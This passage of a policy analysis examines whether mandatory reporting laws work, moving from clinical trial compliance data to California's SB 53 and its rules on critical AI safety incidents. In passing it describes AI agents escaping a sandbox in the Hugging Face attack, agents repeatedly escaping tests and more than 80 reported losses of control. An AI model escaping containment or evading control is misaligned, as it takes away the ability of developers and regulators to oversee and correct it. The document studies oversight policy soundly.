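The best measurements of compliance come from medicine, because clinical trials that must report their results appear on a public register. Since 2008, US law has required the sponsors of many trials to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov, usually within a year of completion.

*Compliance with mandatory reporting of clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (Prayle, Hurley and Smyth, 2012) looked at trials that finished in 2009. Of the 738 that had to report results within a year, 163 (22%) had done so. Another 727 were covered by the law but not yet required to report, mostly because regulators had not approved the product, and 76 of these (10%) had posted results. The duty may therefore have roughly doubled reporting. But the two groups differed in other ways, and companies with an approved drug may have been more willing to publish anyway.

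*Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covers 4,209 trials that were due to report under stricter rules that took effect in 2017. Sponsors had reported results for 41% of the trials on time and 64% by the time of the study, so more than a third still had none. Drug and device companies did better than universities and hospitals. The improvement on 2009 is encouraging, but it can't all be credited to the new rules because the studies covered different sets of trials.

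Sponsors ignored the law this often even though fines can exceed $10,000 a day and anyone can look up which results are late. The government has rarely collected those fines.

These figures suggest that a duty to report increases disclosure, but that many organisations will ignore it if they expect no punishment. Large AI developers might comply more often, since they have legal departments and attract more attention than most hospitals. But nobody could measure this in the same way, because there is no public list of the AI incidents they should have reported.

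### Objections to reporting laws

Critics say that companies can comply by disclosing very little. SB 53 requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether it involved internal use of a model. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI could have met those requirements in a paragraph that left out the missed warnings and the number of agents. Arnold and Llerena list many questions that such a report would leave open, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, how long detection took and whether similar incidents had happened before. They propose giving agencies the power to investigate and to decide what reports must contain. A brief notice would still be useful if it led to an investigation, because officials can't ask about an incident they don't know happened.

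Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* objects that developers don't have to report the specifics of a danger until it has caused harm. This is mostly right, but the law's fourth kind of incident requires no harm. Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A summary could mention agents that keep escaping from tests, but only if the developer has assessed that risk.

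Confidentiality limits the law's value to the public. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and CalMatters (2025) notes that the law's transparency rules stop short of full public visibility. The legislature's reason was that reports could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. This is a good reason to withhold details of an unrepaired software flaw, but a weaker one once the flaw is fixed. Outside experts raised many of the most useful questions about the Hugging Face attack, which they could do only because the companies had published what they knew.

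SB 53's publication requirements have already given outsiders something to check. In February 2026 a watchdog group compared OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex with the company's published safety commitments and accused it of breaking the law (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The group could not have made a similar comparison with a confidential incident report.

A duty to report can also make staff less frank. Employees who know that an official may read their notes might avoid writing "loss of control", or might discuss a worrying test only by phone. A company could even run fewer tests. Arnold and Llerena suggest minimum standards for risk assessments, so that a developer can't avoid reporting by not looking for risks. They would also let companies submit some information anonymously. In aviation, American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes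 to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. Similar protection for AI developers would have to exclude deliberate concealment, which the law is meant to prevent.

The fines are also small. The $1 million maximum is at most 0.2% of a large frontier developer's revenue, since the category starts at $500 million. If a company thought it had a one-in-three chance of being caught, hiding an incident would cost it about $333,000 in expected fines. Honest disclosure might cost far more in lost customers and lawsuits. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no civil penalty under the Act. The EU's maximum fine rises with turnover, so a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million. Few companies would risk that to hide an ordinary failure if they believed the AI Office might find out.

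### What California still has to settle

*Trust but Verify*, the November 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls SB 53 a critical first step. It says California still has to decide which companies the rules should cover, how detailed their safety frameworks should be and how to sort incident information. It also recommends that the state make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and that it strengthen the organisations that test models and check companies' claims. The report's contributors know the subject well, but some have since taken jobs with interested parties. One writer now works at Cal OES, another works at Anthropic, and an advisory group member has joined OpenAI.

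California will have more incidents to sort if it widens the definition. According to the state, OpenAI alone has admitted to more than 80 losses of control. METR and Redwood sent three people to OpenAI for six days to study one incident, the Hugging Face attack, for a total of 18 working days. At that rate, 80 incidents would take one person 1,440 working days, or about six years. Most would need much less time, but someone would first have to work out which ones. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple initial notice, with a fuller report later or when officials request it. That would let the office spend its time on the worst cases.

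A wider definition also has to be clear enough to enforce. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and four years later a reportable incident still had no settled definition, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The Act requires a yearly review, starting by January 2027, but only of its definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The review doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident, and Cal OES has no general power to rewrite it. Snow told the hearing that his office was still evaluating the thresholds and would work with the legislature if they needed to change.
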